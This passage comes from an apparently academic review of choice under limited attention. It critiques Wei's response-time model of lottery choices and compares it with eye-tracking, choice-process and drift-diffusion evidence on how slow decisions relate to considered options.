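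The evidence supports part of this explanation. Aguiar and colleagues estimated that 32% of people considered every lottery except lottery 5 when they had to do the hardest sums. When there were no sums to do, lottery 5 received as much attention as lotteries 2 and 3. But their estimate of tastes already corrects for this inattention, and it still puts lottery 5 first for far fewer people.

The 23% also consists of people whose σ lies in a range only 0.01 wide, while the ranges on either side contain nobody. If σ were spread evenly between −1 and 1, about half a percent of people would fall in that range. It would be surprising if nearly a quarter of the population did, even though tastes may well bunch together.

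When Wei no longer treats the tokens as an outside option that everyone ranks last, the share who like lottery 5 best rises from 23% to 32%, while the first and last groups fall to 26% and 42%. He describes the results as very similar. That is fair for those two groups, but the 9-point rise for lottery 5 is more than two-thirds as large as the 13-point gap he set out to explain.

### Fitting the same choices without a taste for lottery 5

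A stronger check shows that the choices can be explained even if nobody likes lottery 5 best. Suppose 40% of people have the first ranking in the table (1, 4, 3, 5, 2) and 60% have the last (2, 5, 3, 4, 1). The next table, which is not Wei's, divides the choices in each bin between these two groups. The first number in each cell is the percentage of everyone in the bin who like lottery 1 best and chose the cell's option, and the second is the percentage who like lottery 2 best and chose the cell's option.

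| Time bin | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Lottery 3 | Lottery 4 | Lottery 5 | 12 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest after zero) | 8 + 6 | 15 + 6 | 10 + 4 | 2 + 16 | 3 + 8 | 3 + 19 |
| 2 | 9 + 6 | 15 + 18 | 10 + 10 | 2 + 11 | 2 + 8 | 3 + 7 |
| 3 | 9 + 6 | 15 + 31 | 10 + 2 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 10 | 3 + 7 |
| 4 | 14 + 6 | 8 + 31 | 10 + 1 | 2 + 0 | 3 + 17 | 3 + 5 |
| 5 (slowest) | 14 + 0 | 0 + 31 | 17 + 1 | 6 + 6 | 0 + 17 | 3 + 5 |

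As response time increases, each group's choices shift only towards options it ranks higher, apart from rounding. The share choosing from any of its lower sets therefore never rises, so an attention rule that satisfies time monotonicity exists for each group. Lottery 5 becomes more popular in the slower bins because people who like lottery 2 best rank lottery 5 second, and they choose it when they notice it but not lottery 2.

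Before rounding, these two groups match the observed share for every lottery to within half a percentage point and the share for the tokens to within 2.4 points. No mix of the six rankings fits better by Wei's measure. The tokens come last in all six, so under the model the share of people taking them can never rise. In the data it rises twice, and a mix can at best even out these rises.

Many other mixes fit equally well. With a suitable attention rule, these include Wei's own estimate and a population in which 20% have the first ranking and 80% rank the lotteries 5, 2, 4, 3, 1. The same choices and times are therefore compatible with nobody liking lottery 5 best and with 80% of people liking it best. Wei's 23% lies inside that range, but the response times give no reason to prefer it to the 10% from the menus.

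His assumptions imply that everyone who chose lottery 3 overlooked a lottery they preferred, because lottery 3 does not come first in any of the six rankings. These people made about 15% of the choices outside the zero-second bin. If some of them made a mistake or simply liked lottery 3, the model would still classify them as inattentive.

### The bootstrap test

Wei tested his fitted model with a method from Kitamura and Stoye's *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016). They tested whether households' spending at different prices could come from a population of consistent consumers, however much their tastes differed. They listed every pattern of choices that a consistent consumer could make, 336,467 in their largest case, and checked whether some weighted average of the patterns matched the observed shares.

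The test statistic is the sample size times the squared distance between the observed shares and the closest weighted average, with each share weighted by a positive number. To find out how large the statistic would be by chance, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Find the closest fit again, but require every pattern to have at least a small minimum weight.
2. Resample the data many times and shift the resampled shares so that they centre on this fit instead of on the observed shares.
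3. Calculate the distance for each resample, with the same minimum weights.
4. Reject the model at the 5% level if the real statistic is larger than 95% of the resampled ones.

The shift in step 2 makes the model true in the simulation. The minimum weights keep the test from rejecting a true model too often. If the true shares lie at the edge of what the model allows, chance will often push the observed shares outside it, and a researcher cannot tell from a sample exactly how close to the edge the true shares are. With the minimum weights, the test treats shares near the edge as if they were at it. For six rankings and 96 people in the smallest bin, one value that Kitamura and Stoye suggest would give every ranking at least 3.6%. A minimum of this kind may also explain why the four middle shares in the menu estimate are identical to every published digit, at 4.905%.

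In Wei's version, the six rankings replace the consumers' patterns, and the simulated attention rule determines what people with each ranking choose. He obtained a p-value of 0.245, meaning that about a quarter of the resampled statistics were larger than the observed one, so he could not reject the model by the usual standards.

A p-value measures how unusual the data would be if the model were true, so it cannot establish his conclusion that the model probably generated the data. Other models might fit as well or better, including one in which everybody considers every lottery and some people choose carelessly.

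The p-value is also hard to interpret because Wei chose the attention rule using the same data on which he tested it. Kitamura and Stoye's list of patterns comes from theory and doesn't depend on what people choose, whereas Wei's rule is the one that best fits his sample, including its random variation. Each resample has different random variation, but the program does not search for a new rule to fit it. The real statistic is therefore too small relative to the resampled ones, which makes the p-value too high. But if none of the simulated rules was very good, the real statistic would be too large and the p-value too low. Repeating the search for every resample would treat the real and simulated data alike. A simpler remedy is to choose the rule using half of the participants and test it on the other half.

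A rejection would also have meant little. Wei points out that it would rule out only the chosen attention rule, and the model might still fit the data under another rule.

The researcher can test all the attention rules at once. Within a ranking, time monotonicity restricts choices only through the lower sets, so instead of simulating attention she can list every pattern of five choices, one for each bin, in which each choice ranks at least as high as the one before. For the ranking 2, 5, 3, 4, 1, tokens, one such pattern is tokens, 4, 5, 2, 2. Each ranking has 252 patterns, and all six have at most 1,512, far fewer than Kitamura and Stoye handled. If no weighted average of these patterns came close enough to the observed shares, she could reject the whole model with these six rankings. The present data would almost certainly pass, because the only misfit is two small rises in the share taking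 the tokens.

### Narrowing the range of tastes

A researcher who wants a single answer could make stronger assumptions about attention. If people with different tastes had the same attention, the 930 free probabilities would fall to 155. If they also noticed each lottery independently of the others, as in Manzini and Mariotti's model, only 25 would remain, one for each lottery in each bin. With the five free preference shares, there would still be 30 unknowns for 25 frequencies. Giving each lottery a fixed visibility and each bin a single factor that scales all of them would reduce the total to 14 unknowns.

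Such restrictions may be wrong. In data on insurance purchases, Barseghyan and colleagues estimated that people who were indifferent to risk considered each of the safer policies 15% less often than extremely cautious people did. They could allow for this because prices differed between customers for reasons unrelated to their tastes. They also assumed that as risk aversion increases, a person's preference between any two policies switches only once, from the riskier to the safer. The six rankings of the lotteries have the same property, but everyone in the experiment faced the same prizes. Randomly varying the prizes and recording response times for each version would combine the two approaches.

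Adding menus would also help estimate preference shares, as Wei suggests. Each randomly assigned menu provides new choice frequencies without adding preference shares to estimate. It also adds new attention probabilities, so Kashaev and Aguiar need a condition linking attention across menus. A researcher could impose that condition and time monotonicity together.

Analysing each inspection cost separately would remove the distortion from pooling easy and hard tasks. The low-cost choices are especially useful because most people probably considered every lottery. If at least 90% did, the share who like lottery 5 best can differ from the share who chose it by at most 10 percentage points. Aguiar and colleagues' estimate of 91% would just meet this condition, but it depends on their model of attention. The researcher could then assume the same mix of tastes at the higher costs. Aguiar and colleagues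 found no significant evidence that tastes differed there (p = 0.49).

If none of this is possible, she can report a range instead of the best fit. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) takes this approach to choices from a limited number of menus. It places no restriction on how tastes are distributed and derives the narrowest bounds on quantities such as the share of people with a given preference that the choice probabilities allow. For response times, she can use linear programming, a standard method, to find the smallest and largest share of people who could like lottery 5 best among all the mixes of the 1,512 patterns that fit the data well enough. On Wei's data, the range would run from zero to at least 80%.

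## Checking response times against direct records of attention

Many populations fit Wei's data because nobody recorded which lotteries people looked at. Someone who chose lottery 2 after reading lottery 5 probably doesn't like lottery 5 best, but someone who never looked at lottery 5 might. Other experiments have recorded attention or search directly, and they give some idea of whether people who take longer have considered more options.

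### Recording the best option found so far

Caplin and colleagues asked students at New York University to choose among sums of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions, such as "seven plus three minus two". Each menu had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option had three or seven operations. The options were not lotteries, because nothing was uncertain once a person had done the arithmetic. Since everyone prefers more money to less, the experimenters knew which option was best and could tell when someone missed it.

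In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per round as a result.

In another version, 76 students could select an option at any time and change it as often as they liked. The computer picked a random moment within two minutes, usually in the first minute, and recorded the option selected then as the student's choice for the round. Students did not know the moment in advance, so they did best by always selecting the best option they had found so far. Economists call this sequence of selections *choice process data*.

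Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, explain what such a sequence reveals. Let S(t) be the options a person has searched by time t and C(t) the option they have selected. If people search option by option and forget nothing, then

C(t) = the best option in S(t), and S(t) lies inside S(t′) whenever t < t′.

Someone who searches like this switches from x to y only if y is better, so they never return to an option after replacing it. With sums of money, the test is simpler because every switch must lead to a larger amount. Final choices alone cannot test the model because they don't show these switches.

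In 67% of rounds, students switched at least once after leaving the starting option, which was worth nothing. Only 10% of rounds included a switch to a smaller amount. This low rate is also evidence against the idea that students looked at everything and miscalculated, because errors large enough to explain their final choices would have caused many more such switches.

Caplin and colleagues then estimated the threshold at which students stopped. They assumed that a student whose current selection is worth v dollars stops with probability Φ(v − r), where r is the threshold. With 20 options of three operations each, they estimated r at $11.18. At that threshold, a student would stop 12% of the time when the current selection is worth $10 and 79% of the time when it is worth $12.

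| Options | Operations | Missed the best option, ordinary version | Missed the best option, random recording time | Estimated threshold, random recording time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.84 |

These thresholds correctly describe about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and 78% when they were long, compared with 50% for random guessing. But the students' thresholds differed somewhat from those that are optimal in search theory. They were higher on larger menus, although menu size should not matter, and there is no evidence that they fell during a round, even though later selections were less likely to count.

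Students who found a large amount with their first selection stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took much longer. Longer response times therefore went with more search, at least as measured by the number of switches. But the number of switches can be a poor measure of how many options a student considered. A student who reads options worth $3, $6 and $14 in that order makes three selections. One who reads a $14 option first and then eight smaller ones makes only one, despite reading three times as many options. A long pause after the last switch is also ambiguous, because the student may have been reading new options or checking the same sum again.

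Students also searched in different orders. About half tended to work down the screen, and when some sums were longer than others, many started with the short ones. Because of these differences, and because students stopped when they found something good, time monotonicity can fail even if everyone's consideration set grows until they stop. The experiment supports the idea that each person's consideration set grows, but Caplin and colleagues did not test time monotonicity.

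Their data could provide such a test. The lower-set condition applies directly, because the ranking is known. On the same menu, the share of students who end up with, say, one of the five smallest amounts should be no higher among slow choosers than among fast ones. But the samples are small, because the experimenters used 12 sets of amounts for each menu size, leaving an average of only 8 to 18 choices per menu at each level of difficulty. Pooling the menus would not help much, because a menu with few large amounts takes longer to search and also leads to smaller final amounts.

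Researchers can collect choice process data for lotteries too, but switches between lotteries are harder to interpret. Someone who moves from lottery 2 to lottery 5 may have just discovered lottery 5, or may have read both earlier and changed their mind. Cooper and colleagues describe an experiment by Gawryluk and Krawczyk in which people stated how much a lottery was worth to them and could revise their answer for 60 seconds, knowing that the answer at any second could be the one that counted. This records how a valuation changes with thought. It provides no evidence about time monotonicity or growing consideration sets, because participants did not search through a menu.

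### Eye tracking with snacks

An eye tracker can detect options that people look at but never select. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, used one to study 41 hungry students at the California Institute of Technology. The students first rated 70 snacks, then chose from menus of 4, 9 or 16. They had three seconds for each choice and faced a $3 penalty if they ran out of time.

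| | 4 snacks | 9 snacks | 16 snacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of snacks looked at | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose the best snack they had looked at | 76% | 73% | 69% |
| The same, if they had picked at random from those | 30% | 20% | 18% |
| Average time before first looking back or choosing | 1.14 seconds | 1.57 seconds | 1.51 seconds |
| Average response time | 1.77 seconds | 1.99 seconds | 2.06 seconds |

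On the largest menus, students looked at only about a third of the snacks, but they usually chose well among those. This is roughly what the two-stage model of consideration and choice predicts. Students looked at more snacks on menus of 16 than on menus of 9, but they didn't search for longer because they spent less time on each snack. Search time is therefore a poor measure of how many options people considered when menus differ in size.

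About a quarter of the time, students did not choose the best snack they had seen, and memory seems to be one reason. They chose it 83% of the time if it was the last new snack they looked at, but only 38% if they had looked at four others since. If a forgotten snack still belongs to the consideration set, the student has failed to choose the best option in the set, which Wei's model does not allow. If it has dropped out, consideration sets do not always grow, and students who search longer may lose good options as well as find them.

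Students were more likely to stop the more snacks they had seen and the better the best one so far. They did not stop according to a fixed threshold or use all the time available. Even after seeing a snack they liked very much, they kept looking at new ones at least half the time. Thresholds may have fitted the sums better because working out a sum takes effort, whereas a student could look at another snack in a third of a second.

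This kind of stopping rule is compatible with time monotonicity but does not guarantee it. Suppose everyone ranks snack a above b and c, and people look at the three in random order. The table gives a constructed example of two versions of the rule. In both, people are more likely to stop if they have seen a, and more likely to stop after two looks than after one.

| | After one look | After two looks |
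|---|---|---|
| **Version 1:** chance of stopping if they have seen a / have not | 50% / 10% | 60% / 20% |
| Share of those stopping who have missed a | 29% | 18% |
| **Version 2:** chance of stopping if they have seen a / have not | 50% / 0% | 60% / 50% |
| Share of those stopping who have missed a | 0% | 36% |

In version 2, accumulated attention on b and c rises from 0% to 36%, so time monotonicity fails. People who see a first often leave at once, and many of those who remain give up after one more look.

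Reutskaja and colleagues report how many snacks people saw on each size of menu, but not how the number varied with response time. Their study supports the idea that people take in more options as a search goes on, with some forgetting, but it does not test time monotonicity. The recordings could be used to test it, since they show the response time and the snacks looked at for every choice. The menus were random, so a researcher would have to label each snack by its rank in the student's own ratings. On the menus of four, she could then check whether students who took longer were more likely to have looked only at, say, their two least favourite snacks.

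### Why pairs of lotteries reveal little about missed options

Most studies of how people read lotteries present only two at a time. If nearly everyone looks at both, accumulated attention on either one alone is close to zero at every response time, so time monotonicity holds almost automatically. People who take longer must then be spending the extra time on something other than finding new lotteries.

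Many of these experiments hide the prizes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen, which people open with a mouse. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, used this method to compare two accounts of how people decide. In one, people weigh every prize by its probability. In the other, the priority heuristic, people compare the lowest prizes first and stop there if the difference is large enough. The predictions of both accounts assume that people begin by opening every box once, which rules out missed lotteries.

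After that, the accounts make different predictions about how often people return to each kind of box. When the lowest prizes decide the choice, the priority heuristic predicts that they receive 40% of all openings and the highest prizes 20%, while the weighing account predicts 25% for each. In the first experiment, the actual frequencies fitted neither account and depended mainly on how similar the lotteries were. The number of boxes a person opens is therefore weak evidence of how many options they considered. The experiment provides no evidence about time monotonicity or growing consideration sets.

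The recording method can also affect what people choose. In *Do Losses Matter?*, Mittone and Papi (2023) offered people a safe lottery and a risky one with the same average payment. Some participants opened one whole lottery at a time, some opened the same feature of both lotteries together, and others saw everything at once. Compared with the other groups, the group that opened features made safer choices when losses were possible and riskier choices when they were not. Opening features also makes it impossible to read one lottery without seeing part of the other. This experiment, too, bears on neither question, but it is a reason for caution in applying results from boxes that hide information until opened to ordinary screens, where everything is visible.

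Even on an ordinary screen, people do not always read one lottery and then the next. Mittone and Papi describe an eye-tracking study by Arieli, Ben-Ami and Rubinstein, who found that people compared prizes with prizes and probabilities with probabilities when the averages were hard to calculate. When the averages were easy to calculate, people mixed these comparisons with reading each lottery separately. Someone who starts by comparing the top prizes has looked at every lottery within a few seconds but has not read any of them fully.

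### More lotteries, closer reading or a second look

A person can therefore take longer by looking at more lotteries, by reading more of each one, or by going back to those they have already read. The five lotteries in Wei's data have 17 prizes between them, each with its own probability, so there are 34 numbers to read. If every number takes one second, some possible searches are as follows:

| What the person reads | Response time | Lotteries looked at |
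|---|---|---|
| The highest prize of every lottery | 5 seconds | 5 |
| All of lotteries 1 and 2 | 8 seconds | 2 |
| All of lottery 5 | 10 seconds | 1 |
| All of lotteries 1 and 2, twice | 16 seconds | 2 |
| Everything once | 34 seconds | 5 |

If some people read lotteries 1 and 2 in 8 seconds and others read only lottery 5 in 10 seconds, the slower group has looked at fewer lotteries. Accumulated attention on lottery 5 alone then rises from 0 at 8 seconds to 1 at 10 seconds, which violates time monotonicity.

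The table also shows that the result depends on what counts as considering a lottery. The person who took 5 seconds considered the whole menu if a glance at a lottery's highest prize is enough, but considered nothing if the whole lottery must be read. A researcher with an eye tracker could report both measures, but she would have to choose one before testing time monotonicity. Both measures are imperfect because people can notice something from the corner of their eye or look at a number without taking it in. Reutskaja and colleagues found that the snacks students looked at were slightly better than average, which suggests that peripheral vision guided their search a little.

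People are especially likely to look at an option again when a choice is hard. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* explains that when two options have similar values, people take longer to choose and their attention has more opportunity to shift between the options. These shifts may change which option people choose without changing the set of options they consider.

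### Three lotteries with gaze and response times

Molter, Thomas and colleagues (2022) recorded eye movements and response times for choices among three lotteries in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*. Each of the 40 participants made 225 choices without a time limit. Every lottery paid a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing, and the experimenters adjusted the prizes so that each participant would find the main lotteries about equally attractive.

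In some menus, one lottery had a slightly smaller prize and a slightly lower probability of winning than another. Participants chose this inferior lottery only about 2% of the time. Anyone who considered only that lottery would have had to choose it, so under the two-stage model this happened in at most about 2% of choices. This does not show that participants always considered all three lotteries, because someone who missed the better version could still have chosen the third.

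Choices varied little with response time. Molter and colleagues split each participant's choices at that person's median time and measured how often participants chose the lottery that the third option was meant to make more attractive. They chose it 2.7 percentage points more often when they were slow than when they were fast if the third option was inferior, and 3.8 points more often if the third option was an extreme alternative. The first difference could easily be due to chance, and the second is borderline. Splitting at each person's own median avoids putting all the slow readers in the slow group, as Wei's comparison does.

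Participants looked longer at the lotteries they chose, and this tendency grew stronger towards the end of each choice. Molter and colleagues explain the choices with a model in which a lottery's score builds up with every look. At each look, the lottery keeps a share 1 − λ of its previous score and gains its full value x if the person is looking at it, or only θ × x if not:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + x, or (1 − λ) × old score + θ × x.

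The higher a lottery's score at the end, the more likely the person is to choose it. On average, the estimates were λ = 0.29 and θ = 0.69. Suppose a person with these values looks at lottery A, then B, then A again, and both are worth 10 to them:

| | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| After looking at A | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| After looking at B | 14.0 | 14.9 |
| After looking at A again | 19.9 | 17.5 |

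The person has looked at both lotteries by the second step, but the lead changes again at the third. A researcher using Wei's model would have to attribute a change in choices between these steps to newly noticed lotteries, even though no one had noticed a new lottery.

This model correctly predicted 74% of choices, compared with 55% for prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice that does not use eye movements. Molter and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the model with eye movements, because people tend to look at what they are about to choose. They also cite experiments in which directing people's gaze towards an option made them more likely to choose it, so looking probably has some effect on choice.

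Molter and colleagues analyse how long people looked at each lottery. They do not analyse whether slow choosers had looked at more lotteries than fast ones, so their results do not test time monotonicity. The results provide good evidence that looking again matters, but they do not establish that consideration sets grow within a person.

A direct test would need a menu on which people often overlook at least one option. If nearly everyone looks at all three lotteries, accumulated attention is close to zero for every smaller subset of the menu, and passing the test is as uninformative as it is with two lotteries. Larger menus would be better, but *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice* notes that there has been comparatively little research on choices among more than four options.

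A menu of five lotteries has 30 smaller subsets, and the researcher could calculate accumulated attention on each directly from the recordings. To compare people with the same preference order, she should ask participants to rate each lottery separately beforehand, as Reutskaja and colleagues did with snacks. Rating the lotteries would make them familiar, so she should leave several days before the main task or use ratings of similar lotteries instead.

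## Slow choices between options of similar value

Someone who has looked at every lottery may still choose slowly if two of them seem about equally good. This is the main alternative to Wei's explanation of slow choices. If it is right, everyone considers the whole menu from the start, and a long response time is a sign of a close decision.

### How evidence accumulation works

Suppose a person is comparing the safe lottery, which pays 30 tokens or 10, with the risky one, which pays 50 or nothing. She imagines winning 50 tokens, then imagines getting nothing, and each thought pushes her a little towards one of the lotteries. Evidence-accumulation models add up these pushes. In the most common version, the drift-diffusion model, the total starts at zero, rises when a thought favours the safe lottery and falls when it favours the risky one. She keeps thinking until the total reaches one of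 two boundaries, taking the safe lottery if it reaches b and the risky one if it reaches −b.

By time t, the total equals v × t plus random noise with variance t, where v is the difference in value between the two lotteries. If v is positive, the safe lottery is better for her, and the formulas that Echenique and colleagues use are

probability of choosing the better lottery = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

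mean response time = (b / v) × tanh(bv).

Here tanh(bv) is the hyperbolic tangent of bv, which is close to bv when bv is small and levels off at 1 when bv is large. Time is in arbitrary units.

| Value difference (v) | Boundary (b) | Chooses the better lottery | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | over 99% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | neither is better | 1.00 |
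| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

In the first four rows, choices become slower and less accurate as the lotteries get closer in value. The last two rows differ only in the boundary, and the more cautious person is slower and more accurate.

### Why slow choices can be worse

If the value difference and the boundary are both fixed, accuracy does not change with response time. A person with v = 1 and b = 1 chooses the better lottery 88% of the time, whether she decides quickly or slowly. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) explain in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* that two effects cancel out. More time brings more information, but people who stop early do so because their information was unusually clear.

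The balance disappears when a researcher pools choices with different value differences. Suppose half of all choices have v = 1, the other half have v = 0.25, and the boundary is always 1. The closer decisions take longer on average, so they make up more of the slow choices:

| Response time | Share with v = 1 | Chose the better lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 76% |
| 1 | 48% | 75% |
| 2 | 37% | 72% |
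| 4 | 19% | 67% |

Pooling of this kind can happen on a single menu, because people differ in how strongly they prefer one lottery to the other. Suppose everyone prefers lottery A to lottery B, but half of them only slightly. The share choosing B then rises from 24% to 33% between the first and last rows of the table. A researcher who assumed a shared ranking and time monotonicity would reject the true ranking and accept the opposite one, even though everyone considered both lotteries.

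Evidence accumulation can also reproduce the earlier example, in which 90% of the faster half and 50% of the slower half chose the safe lottery. Suppose 40% of people strongly prefer the safe lottery (v = 10) and the other 60% find the two lotteries equally good. With a boundary of 1, the first group chooses the safe lottery almost at once. The faster half therefore consists of the first group, who make up 80% of it, and the fastest sixth of the second group, who make up the other 20%. Half of that 20% choose the safe lottery, so 90% of the faster half choose it overall. The slower half contains only people who find the lotteries equally good, so it splits evenly.

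In this example, time monotonicity holds because nobody overlooks anything, but preference stability fails because everyone who clearly prefers the safe lottery is in the faster half.

### When people don't know how close the options are

A constant boundary is the best policy for someone who knows how far apart the options are but not which one is better. If her evidence is evenly balanced after a long time, she is no closer to knowing which is better than when she started. Fudenberg and colleagues argue that people choosing between two ordinary options rarely know the size of the difference. When their evidence stays balanced, they have reason to believe that the options are nearly equal and that a mistake would matter little. Each new impression also changes their estimate less than the one before. Both are reasons to stop, so the best boundary eventually shrinks towards zero, roughly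 in proportion to 1/t.

Accuracy falls as the boundary falls. If the boundary at time t is b(t) and the drift rate is v, people who stop at that time choose the better option with odds of e^(2 × v × b(t)). With v = 1, accuracy is 88% when the boundary is 1, 73% when it is 0.5 and 62% when it is 0.25.

The best boundary may not fall at every moment, so accuracy may sometimes rise with response time for a given pair of options. But Fudenberg and colleagues prove that accuracy never rises with response time on average over many pairs if the person has correct expectations about how much the options differ in value. Those expectations depend on what she is choosing. Because houses usually differ more in value than lunches, the researchers expect people to think longer about two houses than about two lunches with the same difference in value.

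These results describe one person making many decisions, or several people who are about equally patient. Less patient people stop earlier and make more mistakes. In the first table, a person with a boundary of 0.5 decides faster than one with a boundary of 2 but chooses the better lottery 73% of the time instead of 98%. In a comparison between people, such as Wei's, slow choices can therefore be better or worse than fast ones, even if everyone considers all the information.

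A quick choice is not always an easy one either. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, studies a person who recognises how hard a problem is and sets the boundary accordingly. He measures difficulty by the strength of the evidence relative to its noise. Suppose the right choice earns 1, the wrong one earns nothing, and each unit of thinking time costs 0.1. The best policy then gives these results:

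| Strength of evidence | Chooses the better option | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 99% | 0.42 |
| 0.67 | 85% | 1.36 |
| 0.29 | 60% | 0.49 |

As problems get harder, people first slow down and then speed up, because beyond some point thinking is not worth the effort. Someone who picks a lottery after a glance at five-number sums may have a clear favourite or may have given up. Gonçalves suggests measuring difficulty instead by how much people's choices change when they are paid one extra cent for choosing a particular option. The change is larger for harder problems.

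### Response times for pairs of lotteries

Experiments with two lotteries are well suited to studying this effect, because few people are likely to overlook one of them. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reports an experiment in which 80 students in Los Angeles chose from ten pairs of lotteries. Each lottery had four equally likely payments. In three pairs, one lottery *dominated* the other, meaning it was at least as good whatever happened and sometimes better. Three other pairs were easy, with one lottery clearly more attractive, and four were hard. Each pair came up three times in its basic form, with other questions in between.

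| Pair | Payments in tokens | Difference in averages | Mean time on first sight | Switched at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated | 17, 17, 18, 18 or 17, 17, 17, 17 | 0.5 | 4.8 seconds | 6% |
| Easy | 23, 23, 30, 30 or 5, 5, 5, 31 | 15 | 6.1 seconds | 3% |
| Hard | 38, 38, 38, 77 or 16, 16, 94, 94 | 7.25 | 13.1 seconds | 39% |
| Hard | 13, 30, 51, 81 or 19, 32, 38, 86 | 0 | 17.6 seconds | 51% |

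The first time students saw a pair, they took about 14 seconds on average if it was hard and about 5 if it was easy. Missed lotteries are unlikely to explain such a large gap. But Agranov and Ortoleva used response times from a pilot study to help design the easy and hard pairs, so the gap partly reflects how they chose the pairs.

The dominated pair in the table is more surprising, because students decided in under five seconds and hardly ever switched, even though its lotteries differ by only half a token on average. If speed depended only on the difference in value, this pair should be among the slowest. Presumably students could see that one lottery was never worse than the other. The ease of comparing two lotteries therefore matters as well as the difference in their value.

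Evidence accumulation also predicts that, on each hard pair, students who switched would be slower than those who always chose the same lottery, because switching suggests a close decision. The switchers took about two seconds longer on two pairs, two seconds less on one, and almost the same time on the fourth. None of these differences was significant at the 5% level.

Later in the session, students saw the same pair three times in a row and knew this in advance. Their average time on the hard pairs dropped from about 10 seconds to under 3 at the second showing, yet 71% of students still switched at least once. Most said afterwards that they had switched deliberately, often to spread their bets, which does not involve overlooking a lottery or misjudging its value.

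Manghi and colleagues repeated the design in Rome with different lotteries. They used a pilot study with 84 people and 60 pairs to select easy and hard pairs, but response times varied little. The three pairs they classified as easy took between 5.4 and 6.4 seconds on average, and one they classified as hard took 7.6. Slow pairs did not always divide people. On one pair that took 8.8 seconds, 89% of people chose the same lottery, while another pair took 7.0 seconds and split them 44 to 56. In the main experiment, with 109 participants, response time did not predict whether a person would depart from their first choice on a pair (p = 0.995). This is evidence against a close link between slow choices and weak preferences, though the test is not strong because the pairs all took about the same time.

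### Sampling one's own tastes

Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues (2018), in *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, offer an account of lottery choice that can explain why dominated pairs are easy. They suppose that a person has no single attitude to risk but a whole range of them, based on past experience. To compare two lotteries, she draws one attitude at random and works out how many tokens for sure each lottery would be worth to someone with that attitude. She notes the difference, draws again and keeps a running average. She stops when

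average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of draws)

is far enough from zero to give her the confidence she wants. The longer she thinks, the less confidence she demands, which has much the same effect as a shrinking boundary.

In their simulations, a person chooses between a sure amount and a lottery that pays 40 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing:

| Sure amount | Chooses the sure amount | Simulated response time |
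|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 7.0 |
| 24 | 2% | 8.5 |
| 26 | 13% | 9.9 |
| 28 | 50% | 11.0 |
| 30 | 92% | 9.6 |
| 32 | 100% | 7.8 |

People take longest to choose when the difference in attractiveness between the two options is small compared with how much it varies from draw to draw. If one lottery dominates the other, every attitude to risk favours it, so the person soon becomes confident even if the difference is tiny. In the simulations, nobody ever chooses the dominated lottery, and choosing an even chance of 60 or nothing over an even chance of 50 or nothing takes 8.36 units of time. If the better prize is 51 instead of 60, the choice takes 8.35 units.

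Navarro-Martinez and colleagues also assume that each draw takes longer when the lotteries have more possible payments. People may therefore be slow on a complicated menu even if they have considered everything and the decision isn't close.

### Choosing the longest line

Researchers rarely know which lottery is best for a given person. The line-length experiments avoid this problem by paying people more for choosing longer lines. People can view only one line at a time, and they misjudge lengths, so they sometimes choose a shorter line even after looking at all of them.

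*An Economist and a Psychologist Form a Line* reports that participants took longer when they chose a shorter line than when they chose the longest. This fits the result of Fudenberg and colleagues, but pooling easy and hard decisions would also make wrong choices slower on average. In the earlier example that mixed value differences of 1 and 0.25, wrong choices take 0.93 units of time on average and right ones 0.85, although accuracy is constant for each difference.

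Everyone wants the longest line, so Wei's assumptions imply that, for any given set of lines, the share choosing a shorter one never rises with response time. If slow choices are worse even within a set, at least one assumption must be wrong. The one most likely to be wrong is that people always choose the best option they have considered, because someone can look at two lines and still pick the shorter one. The experiments also showed signs of fading memory, which can make people lose track of the longest line. People may make fewer such errors when lottery payments are written on the screen.

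### Recovering preferences without a model of attention

If a larger difference in value makes a choice faster, researchers can use response times to measure how strongly people prefer an option. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) do this for choices between two options, asking which has the higher value on average. They let the difference in value vary between people or occasions and make no assumption about the form of that variation.

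The option most people choose can have the lower average value. Suppose 70% of people value x at 1 token more than y, and 30% value y at 5 tokens more than x. Most people choose x, but y is worth 0.8 tokens more on average. Response times reveal this because the 30% have a stronger preference and so choose faster.

Let p be the share choosing x, and let F(x)(t) and F(y)(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices made by time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x must be at least as good as y on average if

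F(y)(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F(x)(t) at every time t.

The condition requires that, at every moment, at least as many people have chosen x as have chosen y. In the example with 70% and 30%, y leads at the start, so the condition fails and the researcher does not wrongly conclude that x is better.

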